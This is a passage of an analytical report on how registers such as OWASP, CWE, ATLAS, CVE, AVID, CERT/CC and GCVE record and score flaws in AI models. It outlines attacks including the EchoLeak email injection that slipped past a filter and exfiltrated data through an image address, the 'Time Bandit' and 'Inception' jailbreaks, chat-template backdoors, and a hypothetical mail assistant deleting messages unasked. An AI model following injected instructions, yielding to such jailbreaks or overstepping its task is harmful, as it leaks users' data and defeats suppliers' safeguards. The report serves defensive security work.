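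OWASP is best known for its list of the ten main risks for web applications. On August 3, OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its equivalent list for applications built on language models. Hundreds of experts contributed, and OWASP says it drew on thousands of real incidents. The list reflects more than incident counts, as its treatment of prompt injection shows.

Prompt injection still ranks first on OWASP's LLM list, although few incidents are on record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which existing defenses keep the number of incidents down, and adds that the risk exists wherever a model reads untrusted input. The defense effect may well be the right explanation, but it is hard to test because attackers could also be choosing easier methods, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion.

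The table shows the 2026 order from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* next to the previous ranks from ReversingLabs and OWASP slides. The last column is a judgment about where a defender would usually look for the cause.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Usual place of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Weights and application together |
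| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Application, sometimes weights |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Application |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Software, data or models from others |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Weights |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Weights |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Application |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search in the application |
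| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Application |

Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list. The mail assistant that deletes messages without being asked would fit this entry, even with no attacker involved. Misinformation, another entry, also needs no attacker. The list therefore includes behavioral flaws that a CNA would usually reject. Its entry for data and model poisoning covers planted backdoors, but jailbreaks have no separate entry.

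OWASP's ranks also make poor identifiers. In 2025 the third risk was supply chain, and now it is excessive agency, so "LLM03" is ambiguous without the year. Even with the year, it refers to a whole category of risk. ATLAS handles changes better. When MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in 2025, the technique kept its place in the catalogue.

### The list for agents

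OWASP has a separate list for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only writing text. OWASP (2025) released this Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025, after more than a year of work and input from over 100 people. The risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10 and include, according to Fidelis Security, goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of an agent's identity, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others.

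The first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", overlaps heavily with "prompt injection" in the other list. In its launch post, OWASP (2025) links the entry to hidden prompts that made AI assistants silently leak data. The name "goal hijack" shifts the emphasis from the text that got in to what the agent then tried to do. That is useful to agent designers, who may have to assume that bad text will sometimes get in.

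One flaw can belong under several headings. If an agent reads a malicious web page, stores the page's instruction in its memory and later misuses a tool, the flaw could reasonably go under three of OWASP's ten agentic risks, and also under prompt injection in its list for LLM applications. Anyone who added up reports by category could count the same flaw four times.

### How CWE came to include prompt injection

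CWE's entries describe types of error, so they come closer than either ATLAS or OWASP to the cause of a flaw. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian proposed *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection, in June 2024. CWE's AI working group gave feedback over several meetings, and MITRE published the entry that November, while CVE's own AI working group was still looking for principles. The CWE group had an easier task, since it only had to describe a type of error and not decide which products had one.

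The CWE entry "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions. The error is in how the product builds the prompt, even though it is the model that fails to distinguish the two.

Like David C, MITRE reasons that a model often cannot recognize a malicious instruction. The application's developer at least knows which text came from outside and can keep it separate, check it or limit what the model may do after reading it. Describing the error this way also suits CWE's purpose, because it gives developers something to avoid.

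However, MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 says the weakness can come from the model as well as the application. It lists training that fails to account for malicious inputs as one possible cause, and retraining as one possible remedy. A CNA could therefore use CWE-1427 for a flaw caused partly by the model's weights.

MITRE rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective fix, which seems much too optimistic for applications like mail assistants. In its first example, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a poem in the style of a pirate. The application can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by a number, which works because valid input is short and predictable. A mail assistant can't restrict its input this way because it has to accept whatever people write in emails.

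In the second example, a developer puts a secret token in an agent's hidden instructions, and a user gets the agent to reveal it in a joke. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, and then keeping secrets out of the instructions. The second suggestion is far better, because the agent cannot leak a token it never received. MITRE also recommends running each test several times, and again whenever the weights change.

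MITRE advises considering a CWE other than CWE-1427 for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections but doesn't name one, which may be why INCIBE used CWE-1427 for the Millie chatbot. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry's latest change to April 30, 2026, and still lists its status as "Incomplete".

A related entry, CWE-1426, covers products that use a generative model's output without checking it properly. Vibe-Trading, the trading agent that passed its model's commands straight to the operating system, had this weakness. The two entries are useful together because a developer who cannot reliably keep bad instructions out of a model's input can still check its output.

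### EchoLeak in all three

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits all three catalogues. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one crafted email could make Copilot leak data without a click from the user. In ATLAS, MITRE splits the attack into twelve steps, each with its own technique.

Researchers wrote instructions that looked like ordinary business text, so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections would miss them. They emailed these to a Copilot user, and Copilot added the email to the material it could search. When the user later asked Copilot for something, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions, which made it look up sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image. The user's software automatically tried to load the image. The request went through a Microsoft Teams address that the security settings allowed, and delivered the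 data to the researchers' server.

This breakdown shows several points where a defender could stop the attack. For instance, blocking the automatic loading of external images would have closed this route even if Copilot had still obeyed the email. In a similar ATLAS case from 2023, Google's Bard leaked conversations through an image address, and the request passed through a Google-owned domain. A company that builds its own assistant could use both cases to check whether its product loads images the same way.

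OWASP's categories are less specific. EchoLeak is a prompt injection that led to the disclosure of sensitive information, so it fits the first two risks on the 2026 list. It also matches the description of Agent Goal Hijack. These labels could help a manager decide what to include in a design review or developer training, but they wouldn't help much with finding the hole in the Teams address.

It is unclear which CWE label fits EchoLeak. CWE-1427, which MITRE classes as a type of command injection, seems to describe the flaw better than CWE-74, the general injection label in Microsoft's record. But EchoLeak is an indirect injection, so it may need a different CWE. Whichever label is right, its main use is to direct developers to how outside text gets into their prompts.

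| Catalogue | Entry for EchoLeak | What a defender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Case study AML.CS0059, with twelve techniques | How the attack proceeds and where to interrupt it |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, Agent Goal Hijack | Which broad risks to plan for |
| CWE | CWE-74 in Microsoft's Record, arguably CWE-1427 | What kind of mistake to look for |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Which product had the flaw, and that Microsoft has fixed it |

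### Which product, which version, and is it fixed?

For a flaw in installed software, only the CVE Record lets administrators check whether their copy is affected. GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces the Record for GitLab's leak of private issues, from which an administrator with version 17.7.2 can see that they need to upgrade. They could not tell this if they knew only that GitLab had "a CWE-1427 problem" or "an LLM01 risk".

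ATLAS case studies sometimes include this information. Microsoft researchers found that a prompt injection could make a GitHub tool based on Claude Code reveal secret keys, and MITRE reports that Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128. For a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, MITRE gives the CVE ID and says a fix exists, but its summary doesn't include the fixed version. These details are in prose, so a scanner can't easily compare them with a list of installed software. MITRE also may not update a case study when a fix comes out later.

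In another case study, researchers emailed an AI customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and got it to send them private customer data. The researchers' prompts stopped working after Microsoft fixed the issue, but MITRE adds that other prompts may still work. A CNA would have trouble listing a fixed version for a jailbreak for the same reason, but MITRE can describe the partial fix in a sentence.

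Even a downloadable model's name may be unreliable. Researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register a deleted account name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and upload a malicious model under the old account and model names. Software that fetched the model by name could then download the attacker's version. People can learn about this technique from its ATLAS entry, but they would need a list of affected files, preferably with hashes, to find out whether they had downloaded one.

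Backdoors can also be placed outside a model's weights. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu put one in the chat template of a common type of model file. The template is a short piece of text and logic that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. The altered template inserted hidden instructions when a trigger appeared, and it worked on 18 models without any change to their weights. A security team that knew only that "model poisoning" was a risk might check the weights, find nothing wrong and keep using the file.

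### Are two reports about the same flaw?

CVE's counting rules determine whether flaws get separate entries. The other catalogues have no similar rules because each entry is meant to cover many different flaws. For example, the Bard and Copilot leaks both used images, but they were flaws in two companies' products and needed separate fixes.

It is harder to count the flaws when two attacks target the same product. In August 2024, nine months before the date MITRE gives for EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Zenity emailed a prompt injection to Copilot. It made Copilot give out the attacker's bank details when a user asked how to pay a supplier. Both attacks relied on Copilot treating a stranger's email as instructions. Fixing that would have stopped both, while blocking only the image request would have stopped EchoLeak but not the bank fraud. A CNA would ask whether the two flaws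 can be fixed independently. ATLAS lists the attacks as two case studies, but their separate numbers don't show that there are two flaws.

A single ATLAS case study can also cover several flaws. One covers a study that found 20 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code, spread across 11 frameworks for language model applications. Under CVE's rules, those could need as many as 20 IDs. EchoLeak, by contrast, has one CVE ID but twelve ATLAS techniques. Counting ATLAS entries, OWASP categories or CWE weaknesses is therefore not the same as counting flaws.

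### How MITRE's catalogues connect

MITRE runs ATLAS and CWE and is also the CVE Program's secretariat. Of the three, CVE and CWE are closely linked. CVE Records carry CWE labels, and MITRE lists CVE flaws as examples in its CWE entries. The examples for CWE-1427 include the LangChain flaw that let an attacker make a server fetch any web address.

The connection between ATLAS and CVE is looser. MITRE cites a CVE ID in a case study when it knows of one, but ATLAS has only about 70 case studies and Maugeri counted roughly 2,000 AI-related CVE Records, so most of those Records can't have a case study of their own.

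ATLAS and CWE barely connect on prompt injection. In the January 2026 version of CWE-1427, MITRE cites OWASP's entry, an IBM article and an academic paper, but not its own ATLAS technique. The ATLAS technique has no references. D3FEND, another MITRE catalogue, is meant to match attacks with defenses, but it doesn't connect the two entries either. On D3FEND's page for CWE-1427, the list of related attack techniques is empty, and MITRE's *Indirect*, the D3FEND page for the ATLAS technique of indirect prompt injection, lists no related parts of a computer system.

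OWASP has done more to connect them, since its 2026 list maps each risk to both ATLAS and CWE. A security team can use it to get from "prompt injection" to MITRE's description of the attack and then to the underlying error. But if the team starts with a CVE ID, the CWE label may be too general to help. For example, Microsoft's EchoLeak Record uses CWE-74, which covers injection in general. A reader would already have to know about the ATLAS case study to find its twelve steps.

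## Which databases outside CVE record individual model flaws?

A few databases outside CVE record individual model flaws, including the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which accepts reports of almost any failure in a general-purpose AI system, and CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, which has published numbered notes on jailbreaks. Neither fully replaces CVE, because AVID currently numbers reports rather than the flaws behind them, and CERT/CC's jailbreak notes don't show when a supplier fixed its model. ATLAS, OWASP's lists and CWE can classify a jailbreak, but none of them gives a particular jailbreak of a particular model its own number.

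### AVID's vulnerabilities and reports

AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit. AVID's documentation describes the database as an extension of the NVD and as a bridge between the NVD, the ATLAS case studies and records of AI incidents.

AVID's taxonomy is much broader than CVE's definition of a vulnerability. When AVID introduced the first version, it described one view for auditors, which sorts failures by their effect into security, ethics and performance, and another for developers, which follows the stages of an AI system's life. A model that gives women worse career advice than men would come under ethics, and a model that is merely inaccurate would come under performance. A CNA would normally reject both flaws because neither has a security impact.

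AVID was also designed with two kinds of entry, vulnerabilities and reports. According to AVID's *Base Classes*, a vulnerability can concern a dataset, a model or a whole system, and a report documents one occurrence of it. Reports come in four types, depending on how much quantitative evidence they contain. The weakest type, an "issue", is someone's judgment of a few samples or even one. A "measurement" has to include numbers.

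The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses AVID-2022-V001 as an example. This vulnerability is gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a language model that Google released in 2018. Two linked reports, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0002, measure the bias in different contexts with different datasets and metrics.

The bias is a model-level flaw, because BERT learned it in training and it comes with the weights. The entry lists one published set of weights, so users can check whether they have the same model. But a CNA would almost certainly refuse to assign the bias a CVE ID, because there is no attacker.

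The same arrangement would suit jailbreaks. If three researchers each found a different wording of the same role-play trick, they could file separate reports with their own success rates, and AVID could link all three to a single vulnerability. Everyone could then refer to the trick by the vulnerability's number.

However, AVID has few such entries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. At the 2026 rate, CNAs publish about 40 CVE Records every four hours.

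### Why AVID now adds only reports

When AVID relaunched in 2026, it changed its scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. The new scope includes open-weight models, hosted assistants such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and applications and agents. AVID keeps its older entries but marks them as legacy.

The relaunch added 277 reports, but many are not about flaws in models. Some are copies of published CVEs in AI software, including flaws in the OpenClaw agent. The three examples Majumdar highlights are also software flaws. An attacker could reach files outside the permitted folder in DB-GPT, get around a permission check in Lunary, and use prompt injection to make GPT Academic run the attacker's code.

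Other reports come from tools that test models directly, such as garak and Inspect AI, and from jailbreak scans by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI. These reports are the most likely to describe model-level flaws. Majumdar doesn't break the 277 down by source, so the total doesn't show how many are model flaws.

AVID has also stopped adding vulnerabilities for now. Majumdar says the community has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work with other organizations on a definition first. CVE's AI working group had a similar problem when its survey produced mixed results. AVID's caution is understandable, but new vulnerability entries could have grouped duplicate reports. Without them, two researchers who report the same jailbreak today would get two unconnected numbers.

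Duplicates could become more common as AVID automates its work. AVID has built a tool that turns a single web page into a structured report, and others that import ATLAS case studies, NVD entries and the results of model tests. These tools save submitters from filling in a long form, which almost all early submitters disliked, but they can also assign a second ID to a flaw that already has a CVE ID.

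According to Pispa and Halunen, anyone can in theory submit a flaw to AVID and get an ID for it, but AVID says it vets submissions. AVID plans a new release every week or two.

### CERT/CC's note on a whole class of models

CERT/CC publishes CISA-sponsored vulnerability notes, whose numbers begin with VU#. A note can cover a single product, many suppliers or, as VU#425163 does, a whole method of building AI.

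That note, from March 2020, is the one on gradient descent that Spring and colleagues discussed. CERT/CC describes the flaw mathematically. If a classifier gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find an adversarial example, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than a small amount ε but gets a different label, *y′*, of the attacker's choosing. In practice, ε can't be arbitrarily small, because a tiny enough change usually doesn't change the label.

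CERT/CC gives three examples. An attacker can alter an audio clip so that speech recognition software transcribes it as a sentence of their choice. Specially made glasses can make a facial recognition system identify the wearer as another person. On a closed course, researchers used stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes. Finding an input that worked took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers in the cases CERT/CC knew of.

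Besides layers of defense around the model, CERT/CC recommended adversarial training, which includes such altered inputs in the training data. This makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee they will fail. CERT/CC also warned that simply cleaning up the inputs doesn't work against an attacker who knows it is being done.

Because the flaw is in a method, CERT/CC notified no suppliers and listed none. It left the severity fields blank, so the note displays a CVSS score of 0, which a careless reader could take to mean that the flaw is harmless. A company could learn from the note that its image classifier is probably vulnerable, but not how its product compares with others or whether a new version is better. These limits fit the view of the CERT/CC analysts who thought the flaw belonged in CWE.

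### Jailbreaks with a CERT/CC number

Two notes from 2025 are much closer to records of individual model flaws. The first, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), has the number VU#733789 and describes a jailbreak called "Time Bandit". The user sets the conversation in a historical period, then gradually moves to forbidden subjects without leaving that period. The jailbreak worked best with the 1800s and 1900s.

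CERT/CC tested the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. This suggests that a filter flagged the request but didn't stop the model from replying. Because CERT/CC reproduced the result independently, the report has better evidence than many bug reports do.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI 45 days before publishing the note, and says that OpenAI has mitigated the jailbreak. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researcher and said the company was constantly making its models more robust. But the note still lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and gives no date for the mitigation, so a customer can't tell from it whether a conversation in early January, for example, was at risk.

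The second note, VU#667211, is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which covers two jailbreaks that work across suppliers. In the first, called "Inception", the user asks the AI to imagine a scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where the AI has no safety limits. In the second, the user asks the AI how it should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between normal questions and forbidden ones.

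Almost identical wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's assistant. Inception also worked on Meta AI. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach increased the risk of misuse.

CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks the numbers VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2, so each technique has one number for all the services it affects. Under the CVE rules, unrelated models would probably need separate IDs. CERT/CC's approach makes the common problem easy to see but each supplier's progress harder to follow.

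CERT/CC's note lists seven companies that it notified in March and April 2025, but includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

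CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the Inception jailbreak, even though the same note includes DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek's statement doesn't deny that the jailbreak worked, so "Not Affected" seems to mean that DeepSeek doesn't accept it as a vulnerability. An administrator who read only the status could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak doesn't work on DeepSeek.

CERT/CC lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X with the status "Unknown" and no statement. Yet it writes that various suppliers, which it doesn't identify, have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Microsoft isn't in the list of suppliers, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

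Some of these gaps come from the format. CERT/CC warns in the machine-readable version of a note that its notes mainly identify suppliers, not specific products, and support only two statuses, affected and not affected. Neither status can show that a jailbreak still works but less often, such as 4% of the time instead of 30%.

As a CNA, CERT/CC can also assign CVE IDs, but none of these three notes lists one. It called Time Bandit a "jailbreak vulnerability" and gave it a public number, so such a flaw was evidently easier to record in CERT/CC's own notes than in the CVE list.

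### Bounties and incident databases

0DIN takes reports about any company's AI system and coordinates between researchers and the affected suppliers. *FLARE-AI*, which surveyed 12 reporting systems, found that 0DIN's form has only ten fields, nine of them required, and asks about the attacker's tactics. 0DIN also has a route to public disclosure and its own severity scoring. It is therefore a natural place to report a jailbreak, especially one that a supplier's own bounty program excludes. Because AVID uses 0DIN's scans, some of 0DIN's findings may also have AVID numbers.

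MITRE runs a separate service, connected to ATLAS, for sharing reports of AI incidents. Its form is the longest in the survey, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. *FLARE-AI* found that MITRE has a process for sharing the reports with others but no route to public disclosure. The lack of public disclosure may encourage companies to report embarrassing attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from using a report as a common reference, as they can with an ATLAS case study.

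The AI Incident Database (AIID) is public, but it mainly records harm that has already happened. Its editors collect incidents reported in the news and give each one a number. People can submit incidents anonymously.

An incident and a flaw can each exist without the other. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write messages that trick people out of their savings. If newspapers report the thefts, AIID could record them, even if nobody knows which jailbreak the criminal used. If a researcher finds the same jailbreak first and reports it privately, there is no incident to record. If ten criminals use it, there could be ten incidents but only one flaw.

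AIID's incidents are therefore good evidence of what goes wrong in practice but a poor way to count or track model flaws. The same is broadly true of the AIAAIC Repository, which independent researchers run, and of the OECD's work on AI incidents. Some countries, such as the Netherlands, use the OECD's common reporting framework internally, but the OECD has not turned it into a public form.

### The National Vulnerability Database

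The NVD gets its entries from CVE, so a jailbreak without a CVE ID won't appear there. An AI flaw with a CVE ID will appear, but NIST may not analyze it because of limits it introduced in April 2026.

NIST explained these limits in a notice on April 15. It had added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. A backlog had been growing since early 2024, and NIST moved its entries from before March 1, 2026, to a "Not Scheduled" category. It may return to them if it has the resources.

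According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST now prioritizes flaws that CISA knows attackers have used, flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software that the government defines as critical. NIST labels everything else "Lowest Priority", although anyone can request an analysis of a particular CVE by email.

Many AI flaws probably fall outside these groups. A prompt injection in a small trading agent is unlikely to affect a federal agency, and attackers may never use it. This matters most when the original Record is incomplete, as MITRE's was for the LangChain flaw. If a CNA published a similar Record today, NIST might never fill the gaps.

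### GCVE and other general databases

GCVE, the Global CVE Allocation System, is the general system most open to model flaws. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response center, leads it. Dulaunoy (2026) describes it in *GCVE* as a decentralized complement to CVE. Like CVE, it has numbering authorities, but each controls its own range of numbers, publishes its own records and sets its own policies.

A typical number is GCVE-1-2026-12345, where the first 1 stands for CIRCL. A 0 in that position means the number comes from CVE. For instance, CIRCL lists a recent GitLab flaw as both CVE-2026-96893 and GCVE-0-2026-96893. The flaw could let an attacker insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly get the agent to run commands.

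GCVE (2025) tells prospective members that each authority decides for itself what counts as a vulnerability. GCVE's (2026) draft on the scope of its records explicitly allows records for hosted services and asks authorities to stay within "vulnerability-related information". The draft doesn't mention AI models, but an authority that considered jailbreaks vulnerabilities could apparently number them without the model developer's consent.

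GCVE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists CNAs, recognized incident response teams and suppliers that regularly publish flaws in their own products as eligible to become authorities. Other organizations can qualify if they have a public disclosure policy and publish new records in GCVE's format. A research group specializing in jailbreaks could meet those conditions.

GCVE also handles disagreement differently from CVE. If a researcher and a developer disagree about a jailbreak, no Root decides between them. Each can publish a record if they are an authority or find one to publish for them. The developer can label its record "opposes" in relation to the researcher's, and readers choose whom to trust. Other labels show that two records are equal, that they overlap, or that one covers part of the other.

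This avoids the long argument over whether refusals are a security policy, but it has a considerable drawback. GCVE intentionally allows several numbers for one flaw, while the main benefit of a CVE ID is that everyone uses the same one. If five authorities numbered the same jailbreak and did not link their records, a customer would be little better off than with five blog posts. Dulaunoy says better guidance on conflicts and duplicates is still needed.

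GCVE's public database opened in January 2026 and combines more than 25 sources. Its records of prompt injections have so far mostly duplicated those on the CVE list. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) defines the database's "AI" labels as a way to show that AI helped write or classify a record, so a search for those labels would find records about ordinary software and miss many flaws in AI.

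Several other general databases also assign their own IDs. GitHub's advisories have GHSA IDs, and some have no CVE ID. They mostly describe packages that developers install, so they suit a flaw in LangChain much better than a jailbreak of ChatGPT. ENISA runs the European Union's vulnerability database, which is separate from GCVE, and China has two national databases, CNVD and CNNVD. A database with its own numbering can list a flaw that has no CVE ID, but its operator may still not consider a jailbreak a vulnerability. It is unclear whether the European or Chinese databases would accept one.

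### The registers compared

| Register | Does it accept model-level flaws? | Who can submit? | Identifier | Size and activity | Use of the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Yes, as reports | In theory anyone | AVID-2026-R0010 | 40 older vulnerabilities; 277 reports added in the 2026 relaunch | Little sign of use by AI developers |
| CERT/CC notes | Yes, in at least three cases | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | VU#667211 | Notes on model flaws from 2020 and 2025 | Links suppliers affected by the same jailbreak |
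| 0DIN | Yes | Researchers, about any company's system | Its own submission number | AVID's 2026 relaunch drew on its scans | Mainly between researcher, 0DIN and supplier |
| MITRE's incident sharing | As part of an incident | Organizations and researchers | No public one | Part of MITRE's work on ATLAS | Not available to the public |
| AIID | Only indirectly, through harm | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Incident number | Editors continually add incidents | Refers to events, not flaws |
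| NVD | Only with a CVE ID | CNAs, through CVE | CVE ID | Nearly 42,000 CVEs analyzed in 2025 | Very wide |
| GCVE | If a numbering authority chooses to | Numbering authorities | GCVE-1-2026-12345 | Public database since January 2026 | Mostly repeats CVE IDs for prompt injection |

CVE differs from the specialist registers mainly in how other organizations use its numbers. OSV, Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu all used curl's CVE ID for the password bug. AI developers do not seem to use AVID or CERT/CC numbers this way when they fix a jailbreak. They may have little need to, since *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

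### A standard flaw report

Another approach standardizes flaw reports and leaves it to others to assign ID numbers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. Longpre and several other researchers have since built a reporting system, *FLARE-AI*, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT/CC.

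They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or undesirable effects. This closely matches the second half of CVE's definition, except that the policy doesn't have to be about security. A jailbreak clearly qualifies, and so does a mail assistant deleting messages without being asked, if that violates its supplier's policy.

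The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers determine which further questions the reporter sees. A third question is about child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes, the system stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

Six fields are required:

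- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

A full report can have up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, the policy it violates and the reporter's disclosure plans. A reporter can also give a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. The identifier could be very useful for a hosted chatbot whose supplier changes the model without giving it a new version number.

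Developers told the researchers that a model's name alone is not enough. A flaw in Claude, for example, may exist only on its website, only in Anthropic's API or only in another company's product that uses Claude. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

The sample report in *FLARE-AI* describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI's models by requesting the probabilities of possible next words. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the researchers extracted the weights of two other models, ada and babbage. Software that matched reports to products by the system field would miss both.

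The finished report is a machine-readable file that the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and AVID use and fill in the fields for a CVE request. A complete request would save a CNA some work, but OpenAI's policy would still exclude even a well-documented jailbreak.

FLARE-AI is available as open-source software and an early public demonstration, and several organizations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried prototypes using real flaws they had found, which helped fix confusing terms and add missing options. There are no results yet on whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

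FLARE-AI also gives each report a unique number, but unlike a CVE ID, this number identifies a report rather than a flaw. Two people who report the same jailbreak get different numbers, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports where anyone could notice the match. Some of the security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that detects similar meanings. Such software could flag likely duplicates, but someone would still have to decide whether they were one flaw and publish a number for it. AVID's vulnerability entries could have served that purpose, but AVID has stopped creating them.

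## Can the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

Even if two reports of the same jailbreak shared one ID number, a security team would still need to know how urgent it was. For ordinary software, teams often look at the CVSS score first. But CVSS can give a dangerous jailbreak a score of zero, and the schemes that several organizations have proposed for scoring AI flaws measure different things.

### How CVSS 4.0 builds a base score

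FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports incident response teams, published the specification for the current version, 4.0, as *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). To get a base score, a scorer answers eleven questions. Five are about how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether they must get past built-in defenses, whether success depends on conditions they don't control, what privileges they need, and whether another person has to do something. The other six are about the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attack reaches.

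The score is based on expert comparisons rather than a simple sum of the answers. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers, including optional ones about current threats and the user's own environment, into 270 groups of similar severity, then used experts' comparisons to rank the groups. Each group has a score, which applies to its most severe combination. The calculator finds the right group, subtracts a little if the answers are milder than that worst case, and rounds to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

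### A mail leak and a jailbreak

In the first case, an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to a customer whose mail assistant reads new messages automatically, and the assistant sends the customer's private mail to the attacker. In the second case, a user with a free account gets a hosted chatbot to explain how to make a poison. Two people scoring these cases might answer some of the scoring questions differently.

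| Base metric | Mail leak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low | High |
| Attack Requirements | None | None |
| Privileges Required | None | None |
| User Interaction | None | None |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | None |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | None | None |
| Availability, vulnerable system | None | None |
| Confidentiality, other systems | None | None |
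| Integrity, other systems | None | None |
| Availability, other systems | None | None |
| **Base score** | **8.7 (High)** | **0.0 (None)** |

The worst combination in the mail leak's group scores 8.8, and the leak itself scores 8.7 after the adjustment for milder answers. If the attack worked only after the customer asked for a summary, User Interaction would be Passive and the score would be 7.1.

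For the jailbreak, Attack Complexity is High because the user has to get past the model's refusal training. Privileges Required is None because an account anyone can open doesn't count as a privilege. But the exploitability answers don't affect the score here, because Debian's *cvss4.py*, a Python version of the calculator, returns 0.0 whenever all six impact answers are None.

That zero depends on rating the jailbreak's impact on integrity as None. A scorer could argue that the forbidden answer is a slight loss of integrity, because the supplier's limit on the model failed. Changing the rating to Low raises the score from 0.0 to 6.3. A rating of None seems more accurate, since FIRST describes a low integrity impact as a limited ability to modify data, and the user has modified nothing. But not every CNA reads the metrics so strictly. INCIBE, for instance, rated the Millie jailbreak's impact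 on confidentiality as High.

### Why harm to people barely counts

The zero is a reasonable description of the chatbot, which has lost no data and still works for everyone else. The people a poisoner might hurt are outside the system, and FIRST lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS.

CVSS 4.0 has two ways to record a risk to human safety, but neither helps much with this jailbreak. A supplier can add a Safety value as supplementary information, which never changes the score. An organization that uses the product can set a Safety value for its own installation, which raises the score. This second value applies when a flaw affects the system's integrity or availability and could predictably cause someone at least a major injury. Those conditions are a much better fit for a hospital pump that an attacker can reprogram than for a chatbot whose user may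 or may not act on a recipe.

The gap matters in practice because bug bounty programs often use CVSS to decide how much to pay. In *Beyond CVSS*, a post for the bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) argues that this approach needs adapting because an AI agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. A program that paid strictly by CVSS score would pay nothing for the poison jailbreak.

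### OWASP's formula for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, starts from the CVSS score and adds points for what an AI agent can do. OWASP reasons that the same flaw can do more damage in a more capable system. For example, a flaw in a reporting tool's database is worse if an agent can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

The scorer rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

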